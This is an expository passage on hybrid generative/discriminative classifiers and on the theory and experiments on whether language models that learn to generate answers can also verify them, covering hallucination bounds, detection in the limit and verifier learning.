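A hybrid can also train some parameters generatively and the rest discriminatively. *Classification with Hybrid Generative/Discriminative Models* (Raina, Shen and colleagues, 2003) does this for messages from online discussion groups, which have a short subject line and a much longer body. Naive Bayes adds up evidence word by word, so the body usually decides the result. Suppose each of 5 words in the subject adds 0.5 to the score for a class, and each of 200 words in the body subtracts 0.02. The subject contributes 2.5 and the body −4, so the total is negative even though each word in the body is very weak evidence.

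The hybrid keeps the word probabilities of naive Bayes and estimates them by counting, as usual. It then averages the evidence within each region of the message and learns how much each average should matter:

$$s(x) = \theta_0 + \sum_{r=1}^{R} \theta_r b_r, \qquad b_r = \frac{1}{n_r} \log \frac{\hat p(x^r \mid c=1)}{\hat p(x^r \mid c=0)}$$

Here $x^r$ is the text of region $r$, $n_r$ is its number of words and $R$ is the number of regions. Generative training fits thousands of word probabilities, and logistic regression fits the few weights $\theta_r$. Averaging also counteracts the double counting of related words. The weight $\theta_r$ acts as the number of independent pieces of evidence that region $r$ provides.

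Fitting the weights to the same training messages used to estimate the word probabilities would bias the weights. For example, a word that occurs in only one training message looks like good evidence for that message's class. Raina and colleagues therefore score each message with word probabilities estimated from all the others.

Their theorem says how many messages this procedure needs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the leave-one-out estimate of the log-likelihood is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value on new messages, for all weights no larger than $\eta$, if the number of training messages is on the order of

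$$\Big[\mathrm{poly}\big(1/\delta,\ 1/\varepsilon,\ \log n,\ \log |W|,\ R,\ \eta\big)\Big]^{R}$$

where $n$ is now the number of words in a message, $|W|$ is the size of the vocabulary and "poly" stands for some polynomial. Weights that maximise the estimate are then within $2\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Vocabulary size enters only through its logarithm, so going from 10,000 words to 100 million merely doubles that term. The number of regions is in the exponent, so the guarantee quickly gets worse as a developer adds discriminative weights. The theorem does not require words to be independent. It also doesn't promise a low error, since it compares the chosen weights only with other weights on the same naive Bayes evidence.

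In tests on six pairs of discussion groups, the hybrid with two regions had the lowest error, or close to it, at every training-set size. Its lead over naive Bayes was largest on small training sets. The hybrid's confidence was also more informative. On posts about atheism and religion, a version that treated each message as a single region reached 95% accuracy on the 40% of posts it was most confident about, while naive Bayes did not reach 95% on any share. That difference would matter to someone who checks only the doubtful cases by hand.

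In *Multi-Conditional Learning*, McCallum, Pal and colleagues (2006) instead fitted every parameter to both the discriminative and generative goals, by maximising $\alpha \ln p(c \mid x, \theta) + \beta \ln p(x \mid c, \theta)$. On 20 text datasets, their hybrid averaged 89.4% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for logistic regression and 86.5% for naive Bayes, and it beat both methods on 15 datasets. It used no unlabelled text. The results were quite sensitive to $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which they chose by testing values on held-out data.

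### Minka's objection

Minka (2005), in *Discriminative models, not discriminative training*, objected to the idea that one model can be trained in two ways. A probabilistic model has one likelihood, Minka argued, and therefore one correct way to train it. Someone who maximises $L_D$ is in fact fitting a different model, with a second set of parameters $\tilde\theta$ for the inputs:

$$q(x, c \mid \theta, \tilde\theta) = p(c \mid x, \theta)\, p(x \mid \tilde\theta), \qquad p(x \mid \tilde\theta) = \sum_{c'} p(x, c' \mid \tilde\theta)$$

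If $\theta$ and $\tilde\theta$ are independent, the likelihood of this model splits into two factors, one that depends only on $\theta$ and one only on $\tilde\theta$. Ordinary maximum likelihood then gives the same $\theta$ as maximising $L_D$, and $\tilde\theta$ has no effect on the predicted labels.

The generative model forces $\theta$ and $\tilde\theta$ to be equal, so the parameters that classify an input must also describe the distribution of inputs. Discriminative training can help because it removes this constraint, which reduces bias but makes the parameters more uncertain.

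Minka's view also shows a weakness in the weighted sum. At intermediate values of $\alpha$, the sum does not come from the likelihood of any well-defined model, as Bishop and Lasserre (2007) point out in *Generative or Discriminative? Getting the Best of Both Worlds*. This makes $\alpha$ harder to interpret and to estimate from the training data, though it is not evidence that the weighted sum predicts badly.

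### Two sets of parameters with a tie

Lasserre, Bishop and Minka (2006), in *Principled Hybrids of Generative and Discriminative Models*, turned this view into a method, which Bishop and Lasserre later described in more detail. They keep both sets of parameters and use a prior to control how far apart they can be. A prior is a probability distribution that says which parameter values are plausible before any data arrive. Their main example is

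$$p(\theta, \tilde\theta) \propto p(\theta)\, p(\tilde\theta)\, \frac{1}{\sigma} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \theta - \tilde\theta \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The last factor shrinks as the two sets of parameters move apart, and the width $\sigma$ determines how quickly. Suppose there is a set $L$ of labelled examples and a set $U$ of unlabelled ones. Leaving aside $p(\theta)$ and $p(\tilde\theta)$, training maximises

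$$\sum_{n \in L} \ln p(c_n \mid x_n, \theta) \;+ \sum_{n \in L \cup U} \ln p(x_n \mid \tilde\theta) \;-\; \frac{\lVert \theta - \tilde\theta \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

When $\sigma$ is close to zero, even a tiny difference between $\theta$ and $\tilde\theta$ carries a huge penalty, so the two become equal and $p(c \mid x, \theta)\, p(x \mid \theta)$ is the generative model $p(x, c \mid \theta)$. When $\sigma$ is very large, the penalty disappears, $\theta$ depends only on the labels, and the result is the discriminative model. Bishop and Lasserre convert this to a scale from 0 to 1 by setting $\sigma = (\alpha/(1-\alpha))^2$, so that $\sigma$ is about 0.012 when $\alpha = 0.1$, 1 when $\alpha = 0.5$ and 81 when $\alpha = 0.9$. The ends of the scale match those of the weighted sum, but the hybrids in between are different.

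Unlabelled examples appear only in the middle term, which does not contain $\theta$. They change $\tilde\theta$, and $\tilde\theta$ affects $\theta$ only through the penalty. An invented example with one parameter shows how much this can matter. Suppose the labels alone favour $\theta = 2$, while plentiful unlabelled data fix $\tilde\theta$ at 5. If the label term is $-\tfrac{a}{2}(\theta - 2)^2$, where $a$ grows with the number of labels, the best $\theta$ is a weighted average:

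$$\theta = \frac{2a + 5/\sigma^2}{a + 1/\sigma^2}$$

| Strength of the labels, $a$ | Width of the tie, $\sigma$ | Best $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 4.97 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.50 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.03 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.27 |

Unlabelled data have the most influence when the tie is tight and there are few labels. If a tie is strong enough to move $\theta$ halfway to 5, ten times as many labels would almost cancel its effect. Moving $\theta$ towards 5 improves the predictions only if the model of the inputs captures something relevant to the labels.

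### Experiments with few labels

Bishop and Lasserre first tried the method on artificial two-dimensional data. Each of two classes had 200 training points in a wide, flat cloud, and only two points per class were labelled. They deliberately modelled each class with the wrong shape, a circular Gaussian (a bell curve in two dimensions). Across ten runs with different labelled points and starting values, accuracy was highest at an intermediate $\alpha$.

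The purely generative model fitted its circles to the overall spread of the points and drew a boundary at right angles to the correct one. The purely discriminative model used only the four labelled points, so it missed the horizontal stretch of the clouds, which was obvious from the other 396. At an intermediate setting, the labels could correct the boundary's direction while the unlabelled points still provided information about the clouds.

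They then tested the method on photographs of eight kinds of object, including cows, faces and motorbikes. Of the 400 training images, 40 had labels, five for each kind. Unusually, the labels also marked which patches of the image belonged to the object. On 800 test images, where guessing would get 12.5% right, a blend again did best. The method's main drawback is that it doubles the number of parameters, so training takes more computation.

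*Semi-Supervised Classification with Hybrid Generative/Discriminative Methods* (Druck, Pal and colleagues, 2007) ran a much broader test, comparing the tied parameters of Lasserre and colleagues with a weighted sum that uses one shared set of parameters, as in McCallum and colleagues' approach. Both hybrids could learn from up to 5,000 unlabelled examples. The table gives their accuracy with 10 labelled examples per class, next to that of logistic regression trained only on the labelled examples.

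| Task | Logistic regression | Shared parameters | Tied parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 58.0% | 59.0% | 64.6% |
| Type of university web page | 64.9% | 67.6% | 72.5% |
| Real or simulated flying and driving | 61.9% | 72.7% | 81.6% |
| Industry of a company web page | 48.6% | 50.4% | 42.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 77.7% | 88.6% | 75.8% |
| Age group of a blogger | 42.2% | 49.8% | 41.1% |

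The shared-parameter hybrid improved on logistic regression every time. The tied hybrid made the largest gain, almost 20 points on the newsgroups about flying and driving, but did worse than logistic regression on three tasks. Druck and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best accuracy on the test data, so these figures show what the methods could achieve with ideal settings.

They attribute the difference to the fact that each shared parameter value must be a direct compromise between the generative and discriminative goals. Tied parameters can fit each goal more freely, but good values can be harder to find. The hybrids are also slower to train. On the flying and driving task, training took 12 seconds for logistic regression, about 12 minutes for the shared hybrid and more than 50 minutes for the tied hybrid.

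*Exponential Family Hybrid Semi-Supervised Learning* (Agarwal and Daumé, 2009) replaced the Gaussian tie between the generative and discriminative parameters with one suited to parameters that are probabilities. With 25 labels per class, this raised accuracy on the film reviews from 69.0% to 76.7%. The best balance between the two objectives varied by dataset. As unlabelled examples were added, it moved towards the discriminative end on the flying and driving task and towards the generative end on the film reviews. A poor choice of balance could make unlabelled data harmful.

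Few labels also make the balance hard to choose. Druck and colleagues note that testing candidate settings on a handful of held-out labels gives unreliable results, and that a larger held-out set would almost certainly be more useful for training. Even a sensible choice adds uncertainty. In *The asymptotic effect of tuning parameters*, Dæhlen, Hjort and Hobæk Haff (2026) show that people who treat the chosen balance as fixed in advance tend to underestimate how much the fitted parameters vary, and they derive large-sample formulas that include the effect of the choice.

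### When a hybrid should help

Bishop and Lasserre's argument gives one reason to move away from each end of the scale.

Moving away from the generative end can help only if the model is misspecified. If the true distribution belongs to the model family, one set of parameters describes both the inputs and the labels, so letting $\theta$ and $\tilde\theta$ differ only adds noise, and the tightest tie is best. When the model is misspecified, the parameters that best predict the labels may differ from those that best describe the inputs, and a looser tie can then help.

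Moving away from the discriminative end makes sense when labels are scarce and unlabelled data is plentiful. The best balance should then lie somewhere in the middle, because $\theta$ is uncertain with few labels, and tying it to $\tilde\theta$ brings in information about the classes from the unlabelled examples. With enough labels, $\theta$ is already close to its best value and the inputs add little.

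A hybrid can help even without unlabelled data. McCallum and colleagues' hybrid used none and beat both the generative and the discriminative model it combined. Adding a generative term did the same in Liang and colleagues' simulation, because modelling the labelled inputs already makes the estimates more stable. Scarce labels and a misspecified generative model do not guarantee that a hybrid will win. All of Druck and colleagues' tasks had few labels, and the generative model wrongly treated words as independent, yet the tied hybrid lost to logistic regression on half of the tasks in the table.

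Patterns in the inputs must also be related to the label. Druck and colleagues give the example of separating posts about Mac hardware from posts about PC hardware. A model of the text might instead group them into posts about hard drives and posts about networking, a real pattern that doesn't help with the task. A model of answers to mathematics problems could similarly group them by topic or length and learn nothing about which ones are correct. Agarwal and Daumé left open exactly when a hybrid beats both purely generative and purely discriminative training.

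### From classical hybrids to language models

Joint training of a language model resembles a classical hybrid in several ways:

| Classical hybrid | Language model |
|---|---|
| Unlabelled inputs | Pretraining text |
| Labels | Verdicts on answers |
| Tie between $\theta$ and $\tilde\theta$ | Weights shared by generator and verifier |

This mapping is inferred from a resemblance, and none of the theorems above covers it. If it holds, a model that has learned to produce text should need fewer verdicts to become a good verifier, and the benefit should be greatest where verdicts are scarce. The classical case for a hybrid is therefore weakest for arithmetic and programming, where automatic checks can easily provide many verdicts and joint training is easiest to set up. It is stronger for proofs and essays, where a person may have to supply each verdict.

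Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, tested a related idea on a reward model that predicts which of two responses people prefer. The model first learned to write both responses to a prompt, without preference labels, and then learned to predict the preference. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the version built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 11.0 points higher than a scalar-head baseline and 5.1 points higher than a baseline that gives its choice as text.

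The result fits the mapping but doesn't isolate the effect of unlabelled data, because the method also uses label smoothing to discourage overconfident predictions. Wang and colleagues found the smoothing critical. They also argue that standard pretraining and fine-tuning do not teach a model how responses correspond to prompts. If they are right, ordinary web text is a poor substitute for unlabelled pairs of prompts and answers.

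The analogy breaks down in at least five places:

- *Modelling text need not separate correct from wrong.* In the classical hybrid, $p(x \mid \tilde\theta)$ is a sum over the possible labels, so describing the inputs involves dividing them into classes. A language model predicts text without any hidden verdict. This may be why, in Li and colleagues' experiment on toxic comments, learning to predict the text before the label gave almost no protection against shortcuts.

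- *Shared weights are not an adjustable tie.* A developer can't set $\sigma$ for a language model, and a large network may use mostly separate parts of itself for the two tasks. Where the tasks do overlap, they can interfere, much as the two goals competed in Druck and colleagues' shared-parameter hybrid. *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a method that calculates separate advantages for answers and verdicts and applies each only to its own tokens, partly to reduce this interference.

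- *The generator's outputs shift during training.* The classical theory assumes that every input comes from the same fixed distribution. Reinforcement learning changes which answers the model gives, so verdicts collected early may concern mistakes that it no longer makes. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, therefore train the verifier on the model's current answers throughout.

- *The wrong answers come from the model itself.* Bishop and Lasserre's photographs existed independently of their classifier. Chen and colleagues build their verification exercises from the model's own solutions, so the same weights produce a mistake and then judge it. A misunderstanding of the problem can affect both steps, and the classical theory has no term for that dependence.

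- *The two tasks often use different prompts.* In the classical hybrid, both parts of the objective process the same input. Chen and colleagues use one prompt to ask for a solution and another to present a solution and ask for a verdict, so what the model learns under one prompt may not carry over to the other. This difference is avoidable, since Pan and colleagues have the model produce its solution and its verdict in a single pass.

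## Whether learning to generate also teaches a model to recognise errors

According to Premise 3, learning to produce answers does not teach a model to judge them. Theory only partly supports this. A generator that is well calibrated and rarely wrong must also be able to tell valid answers from random errors. But that guarantee doesn't cover the errors the generator itself tends to make, which are the ones self-verification has to catch.

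### The Is-It-Valid problem

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved an inequality that relates a model's errors in generation to its errors in classification. They divide all plausible strings into valid strings $\mathcal V$ and errors $\mathcal E$. A base model $\hat p$ has a generation error, $\mathrm{err}$, equal to the total probability it gives to strings in $\mathcal E$. They assume that the training text contains only valid strings. Real text also contains falsehoods, which should only raise the error rate.

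The *Is-It-Valid* problem is a classification test built from the same two sets. Half of the test strings come from the training distribution, so they are valid. The other half are errors picked at random, with every error equally likely. A language model can take this test without any training on verdicts. It accepts a string if $\hat p$ gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, where $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. The threshold is the probability each error would have if the model produced nothing but errors and spread them evenly. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of test strings that the model misclassifies, then

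$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|} - \delta$$

The ratio $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of training text above it.

A second version of the theorem includes prompts. Each prompt $x$ has its own valid replies $\mathcal V_x$ and errors $\mathcal E_x$, the threshold is 1 divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt, and

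$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{\max_x |\mathcal V_x|}{\min_x |\mathcal E_x|} - \delta$$

Questions about people's birthdays fit this version. Each has two valid replies, the correct date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates. If the model misclassifies 40% of the test items and $\delta$ is 0.02, its generation error is at least $0.8 - 2/364 - 0.02$, or about 0.77.

Such numbers could arise from a hypothetical model that has memorised 20% of the birthdays and spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates for everyone else. Each of those dates gets probability 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all, including the correct one. It therefore gets half of the test items wrong for 80% of people, which makes $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ equal to 0.4. Since this model has $\delta = 0$, the theorem gives a lower bound of 0.79 on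 its generation error, compared with an actual error of 0.80.

### Why misclassification leads to bad answers

The proof deals separately with the classifier's two kinds of mistake. Take the birthday threshold of 1/364.

The classifier accepts a wrong date only if the model gives it a probability above 1/364. That date makes up 1/728 of the test items for that person, because half of the test consists of errors, split equally among 364 wrong dates. Each accepted error therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the misclassification rate.

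When the classifier rejects correct dates, calibration implies that the model also generates wrong ones. Suppose 80% of the replies in the training data fall below the threshold. A calibrated model then also produces below-threshold replies about 80% of the time. Each person has only two valid replies, and any reply below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/364, so nearly all of these below-threshold replies must be wrong dates.

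Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps $\delta$ small. If the model gave too little probability to strings above the threshold, scaling those probabilities up would lower the pretraining loss, so training would not yet have reached a minimum. A model can escape the bound by giving up calibration. For example, a model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but its $\delta$ is large because its output looks nothing like the training data. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucinations (plausible falsehoods) are inevitable.

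For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they also estimate that a base model's error rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the facts that appear once give an estimate of how many never appear. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version of this result that didn't include prompts or "I don't know" replies. They found no statistical reason for a pretrained model to make errors in arithmetic or on facts that appear many times.

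A verifier trained on the same text has no advantage on birthdays that the text doesn't contain. Since nothing in the text indicates the correct date, any rule for accepting and rejecting dates will get half of the test items wrong on average, and the best the verifier can do is report uncertainty.

### What a good generator can already classify

Rearranged, the inequality puts a ceiling on misclassification:

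$$\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{err} + \frac{\max_x |\mathcal V_x|}{\min_x |\mathcal E_x|} + \delta\right)$$

A model that gets 5% of birthdays wrong, with $\delta = 0.02$, must classify at least 96% of the test items correctly. In this sense, learning to generate also teaches the model to recognise errors, since its training included no verdicts on whether answers were correct.

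The ceiling is less useful for models trained with reinforcement learning, which can worsen calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce charts from OpenAI showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. If $\delta$ rose to 0.3 in the birthday example, the theorem would guarantee only 82% accuracy.

It also guarantees nothing when there are as many valid replies as errors, because the ratio is then 1. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions with one correct answer. If there are at least $C$ choices, and no model in a family can get its misclassification rate below $\mathrm{opt}$ with any threshold, then

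$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\mathrm{opt}$$

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the example of a trigram model, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. The model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model cannot tell them apart. Its misclassification rate is at least one half, and with two choices its generation error is also at least one half. The model fails at classifying and generating for the same reason, and more data would not help.

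### The errors that the threshold accepts

The guarantee applies to errors picked uniformly at random from all the possibilities, and a model's own errors are rarely distributed that way. In the notebook problem, a random wrong answer might be 3,917 dollars, but a model is far more likely to answer 8 dollars by leaving out the pen.

Suppose a second model has narrowed each person's birthday down to ten dates, one of which is correct, and gives each date a probability of 10%. It is perfectly calibrated, since dates given a probability of 10% are correct 10% of the time. All ten probabilities are above the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier accepts those dates and rejects the other 355.

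| Source of the wrong dates | Share that the classifier rejects |
|---|---|
| Picked evenly from all 364 | 97.5% |
| Produced by the model | 0% |

The classifier misjudges only about 1% of the items in the Is-It-Valid test, yet 90% of the model's answers are wrong and the classifier accepts all of them. Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because all ten dates have the same probability. A cut-off of 50% would reject the correct date along with the wrong ones. That could still be useful to an overseer, who would learn that the model is unsure.

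How well the threshold works on a model's own errors therefore depends on why the model makes them. The first invented model had learned nothing about most birthdays, so it spread its probability thinly over many wrong dates, and the threshold rejected them all. A model that has confused two people with the same name might give 90% of its probability to one wrong date, and any sensible threshold would accept that date. Such systematic mistakes are the worst case for self-verification, and experiments find that models often accept their own wrong answers.

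### Learning to detect errors from correct text alone

Comparing probabilities with a threshold is only one way to build a verifier by training on correct text. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked whether any algorithm could turn such training into a verifier. They used a framework that E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967 to study how a learner could identify a language from examples.

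A "language" here is the set of all true statements in one possible world. The detector has a list of candidate worlds, one of which is real, and receives the statements in the real world's language, $K$, one at a time, possibly with repeats. It can also check whether the model under test would produce a given statement. After each statement it receives, it outputs a guess about whether the model's set of possible outputs, $G$, contains anything outside $K$. The detector succeeds "in the limit" if all its guesses are correct after some finite number of steps.

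Karbasi and colleagues proved that detection is possible for a list of worlds exactly when an algorithm could identify the real one from the same statements. This identification is known to be impossible for most lists.

A standard argument shows the source of the difficulty using statements numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In one candidate world, every statement is true. For each number $n$, there is another in which only the first $n$ are true. The model under test produces every statement, so it hallucinates in all of these worlds except the one where every statement is true.

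Suppose the detector keeps receiving statement 1. Eventually it has to guess that the model hallucinates, because statement 1 may be the only true statement. Statement 2 then arrives and repeats until the detector again guesses that the model hallucinates. The same happens with statement 3, and so on forever. Every statement eventually appears, so all of them are true and the model never hallucinated, but the detector has guessed wrong infinitely many times.

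True statements can rule out a candidate world in which any of them is false, but they can never rule out one in which they all hold alongside statements that are false in the real world. A working hallucination detector could rule it out, because if it were given the candidate world's statements as a model's output, it would report the false ones. Karbasi and colleagues use this to turn a detector into a method of identifying the real world.

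For some lists, correct text is enough to detect errors. If the true statements in world $i$ are the multiples of $i$, the smallest number received so far eventually equals $i$, which identifies the world. Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly present this list as one where detection is impossible, but the mistake doesn't affect their theorem.

Adding labelled errors makes detection possible for every list. The detector now receives every statement, labelled true or false. It guesses that the model hallucinates as soon as it finds a statement labelled false that the model would produce. Any such statement will turn up after a finite time, and the detector never raises a false alarm if there are none.

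This contrast bears on Premise 3 because fine-tuning on correct answers gives a model only positive examples, while joint training also uses wrong answers labelled as wrong. Karbasi and colleagues see their result as support for training on expert feedback. An automatic check that marks answers B and C in the notebook problem as wrong supplies the same kind of label.

### The limits of "in the limit"

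The positive result is weaker than it looks because the detector eventually receives a label for every statement, so it never has to generalise from one statement to another. It also classifies the model as a whole, whereas an overseer wants to know whether a particular answer is correct. A model that would produce one falsehood among billions of truths is classified the same way as a model that is always wrong.

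Success in the limit also puts no bound on training time. Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026) note in *PAC Learning to Sample* that most guarantees of this type are qualitative, because the training time is finite but unspecified. A detector could therefore satisfy the definition and still need more statements than anyone will ever write. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors reliable detection requires and whether it can tolerate wrong labels.

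The same framework appears to contradict Kalai and colleagues, who describe generating valid outputs as harder than classifying them, but the two results concern different tasks. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed in 2024 that generation in the limit is possible for every countable list of infinite languages from correct examples alone, which makes generation easier than detection in this framework. Their generator only has to produce new valid statements and may stick to a safe subset, while Kalai and colleagues' bound is about models that match the distribution of their training text. Karbasi and colleagues' detector must also handle any set of outputs, whereas the Is-It-Valid classifier faces only random errors.

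Kalavasis and colleagues study generation under limits on data and computing time, rather than requiring only eventual success. Their learner receives random valid strings and must build a sampler that draws nearly uniformly from all valid strings. With unlimited computing time, the number of examples it needs scales with the VC dimension, a standard measure of the complexity of a class of classifiers. They also construct a class of languages for which learning to sample is efficient, but learning to classify strings online is infeasible under a standard cryptographic assumption. In online learning, an adversary chooses the examples and the learner must make few mistakes in total. Classifying randomly drawn examples remains easy for this class, so the result does not show that generation is easier than verification in general.

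### Four kinds of generation-verification gap

Much of the disagreement about whether verification is easier than generation comes from using one name for several gaps between them. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates computational, factual and aesthetic gaps, and learning theory adds a statistical one.

| Kind of gap | Why verifying may be easier | Example |
|---|---|---|
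| Computational | A check takes fewer steps than a search | Confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633, compared with finding the factors of 8,633 |
| Statistical | A good check takes fewer examples to learn | Learning which solutions work, compared with learning to imitate an expert |
| Factual | Recognising a fact takes less exposure than recalling it | "Is Paris the capital of France?", compared with "What is the capital of France?" |
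| Aesthetic | Quality is easier to recognise than to produce | Preferring a stronger model's prose |

A model benefits from a computational gap between solving and checking only if it has learned the quick check. The size of the gap depends on the problem and varies greatly. Checking the notebook answer means redoing the same three calculations, so it saves almost no work. It is still unknown whether every problem with a quick check also has a quick solution, which is the P versus NP question.

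Davidson and colleagues support the factual gap partly with the general claim that learning a boundary between classes is easier than learning the full joint distribution. The results for naive Bayes show that this isn't always true, so a statistical gap has to be shown for each pair of learners. Razin and colleagues proved in 2025 that a model can verify correct answers without being able to generate them.

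### How models learn and lose facts

Early experiments suggested that language models were weak judges. *Self-[In]Correct* (2024) found that models sometimes judge no better than they generate. Karbasi and colleagues cite work from the same year by Kamoi and colleagues in which language models were poor at finding errors in other models' answers. A May 2026 study by Davidson and colleagues had more favourable results, at least for simple facts.

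Davidson and colleagues invented facts so that no model could have seen them before, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The dataset had 25 facts in each of six categories, including medicine and politics, with ten paraphrases of each fact. They fine-tuned eight open models, two sizes from each of four families, on these sentences. They then asked each model to name the cure, confirm the correct cure and reject a wrong one. None of these questions appeared in the training data.

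Every model learned to verify before it learned to generate. For part of training, a model could judge cures well above chance but almost never name the right one. More training usually closed this gap, but not for the smaller Phi-4 model. The training loss did not show when the gap opened or closed, so a developer who monitored only the loss would miss it.

This is evidence against the strongest version of Premise 3. The models learned only to predict true sentences, yet they became able to judge claims about those facts without seeing any verdicts. But they could already answer yes-or-no questions, so the experiment shows that models can apply an existing ability to verify to newly learned facts. It leaves open whether learning to generate creates that ability.

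Davidson and colleagues then continued training the models on unrelated facts. The models quickly lost the ability to produce the invented facts, but their accuracy at verifying those facts fell more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in the larger models.

In a third experiment, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer in each fact with a new one and trained on the updated sentences. The models then produced the new answer but still confirmed the old one as well, which they call a "multi-verse" state. The new sentences never stated that the old answer was wrong, so the result fits the theory of detection from correct text, in which true statements never rule out that other statements are also true. News and reference works often give the new version of a fact without retracting the old one.

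To see whether larger models behave similarly, Davidson and colleagues asked the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families about closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could often both produce and verify the most widely covered facts. They could verify less widely covered facts but not produce them, and could do neither with the most obscure ones.

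Basketball games from around 2013 fell in the middle group. GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, confirmed the right score 80% of the time and rejected an altered score 88% of the time. A coin toss would get half of the yes-or-no questions right but almost none of the scores, so these figures are not directly comparable. Verification still helps to settle a dispute. If one person has the right score and another has a wrong one, the model accepts only the right score 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88), assuming its two verdicts are independent. It accepts only the wrong score 2.4% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time.

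Several findings are less encouraging for oversight. Smaller models distilled from larger ones kept more of the ability to accept correct statements than of the ability to reject wrong ones. More reasoning did not close this gap, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements. GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest of these models, declined to answer most questions about less well-covered facts but still judged whether statements about them were true.

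Most importantly for Premise 3, the researchers supplied the candidate answers, so an altered basketball score may not be an error that GPT 5.4 would have made itself. Davidson and colleagues define a measure for a model's judgements of its own outputs, but they focus on claims a user might bring to it. Their results show that models can recognise some facts they cannot recall, which is different from recognising when their own recall has failed.

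### Imitating experts or labelling a model's own answers

The statistical gap concerns how much data each kind of training needs. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to improve a base model with $n$ examples. The first trains the model to imitate $n$ correct expert solutions. The second samples $n$ solutions from the base model, labels how good they are, trains a verifier on the labels and then trains the model to score well with that verifier.

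The measure of success is a reward that depends on both correctness and speed. The model can write up to $H$ tokens. It earns nothing until it reaches the correct solution, then one point for each remaining token. If $H$ is 1,000, a model that solves the problem after 300 tokens earns about 700 points.

The shortfall is how far the trained model's reward falls below that of a very good expert. Imitation's worst-case shortfall is at least on the order of $H/\sqrt n$. With a verifier, the shortfall is at most on the order of $H/n$, apart from factors for the verifier's complexity and for how often the base model finds good solutions. Ignoring those factors, when $H = 1{,}000$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the shortfall is 10 points for imitation and 0.1 points for the method with a verifier. Reducing the shortfall to a tenth requires a hundred times as many examples for imitation, but only ten times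 as many for the method with a verifier.

Imitation does badly because correct solutions can vary widely. Some reach the answer directly and others take unnecessary steps. A model trained only on correct solutions gets no signal about which to prefer, but labels on its own attempts can provide that signal.

The result depends on two conditions, heterogeneity and anti-concentration. *Heterogeneity* means that the base model's solutions to the same problem differ widely in how efficient they are. If they don't, imitation can also do well. *Anti-concentration* means that the base model has a reasonable chance of sampling a solution clearly better than its average. If the model always writes the same solution, the verifier has no better one to select. Setlur and colleagues found that both conditions held in the pretrained models they examined.

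They also tested the prediction on an artificial task. Each input was five symbols that stood for five others under a fixed but hidden code. To solve the task, a model had to write the five symbols they stood for in a row somewhere in its output. They trained one copy of GPT-2 XL, a small language model, to imitate correct outputs, and another by reinforcement learning with a learned verifier. The second did better, and its lead grew more than proportionally as they increased the training data and output length together.

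This strongly supports using labels, but supports Premise 3 only indirectly. Setlur and colleagues count reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a method based on verification, even without a learned verifier, because it uses labels on the model's own answers. Their theorem therefore separates imitation from learning with rewards. It doesn't show that a model trained with such rewards can give accurate verdicts, and in practice that training often leaves the model's ability to verify unchanged.

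### Training a verifier for each step

In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) studied verifiers that judge a solution one step at a time. They distinguish *soundness* mistakes, in which the verifier accepts a wrong step, from *completeness* mistakes, in which it rejects a correct one. Soundness mistakes lower the true negative rate and completeness mistakes lower the true positive rate. Their verifier learns online, from solutions that may arrive in any order, and they assume that some verifier in a known class is always right.

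Avoiding every soundness mistake can greatly increase the total number of mistakes. With 1,024 candidate verifiers, a learner that follows the majority of those not yet ruled out makes at most 10 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them. A learner that must never accept a wrong step can make as many as 1,023. This happens when each verifier rejects a different solution and accepts all the others, so the learner has to reject every new solution in case it is the bad one. If it were allowed one soundness mistake, it could accept everything until it met the bad solution, which would identify the correct verifier.

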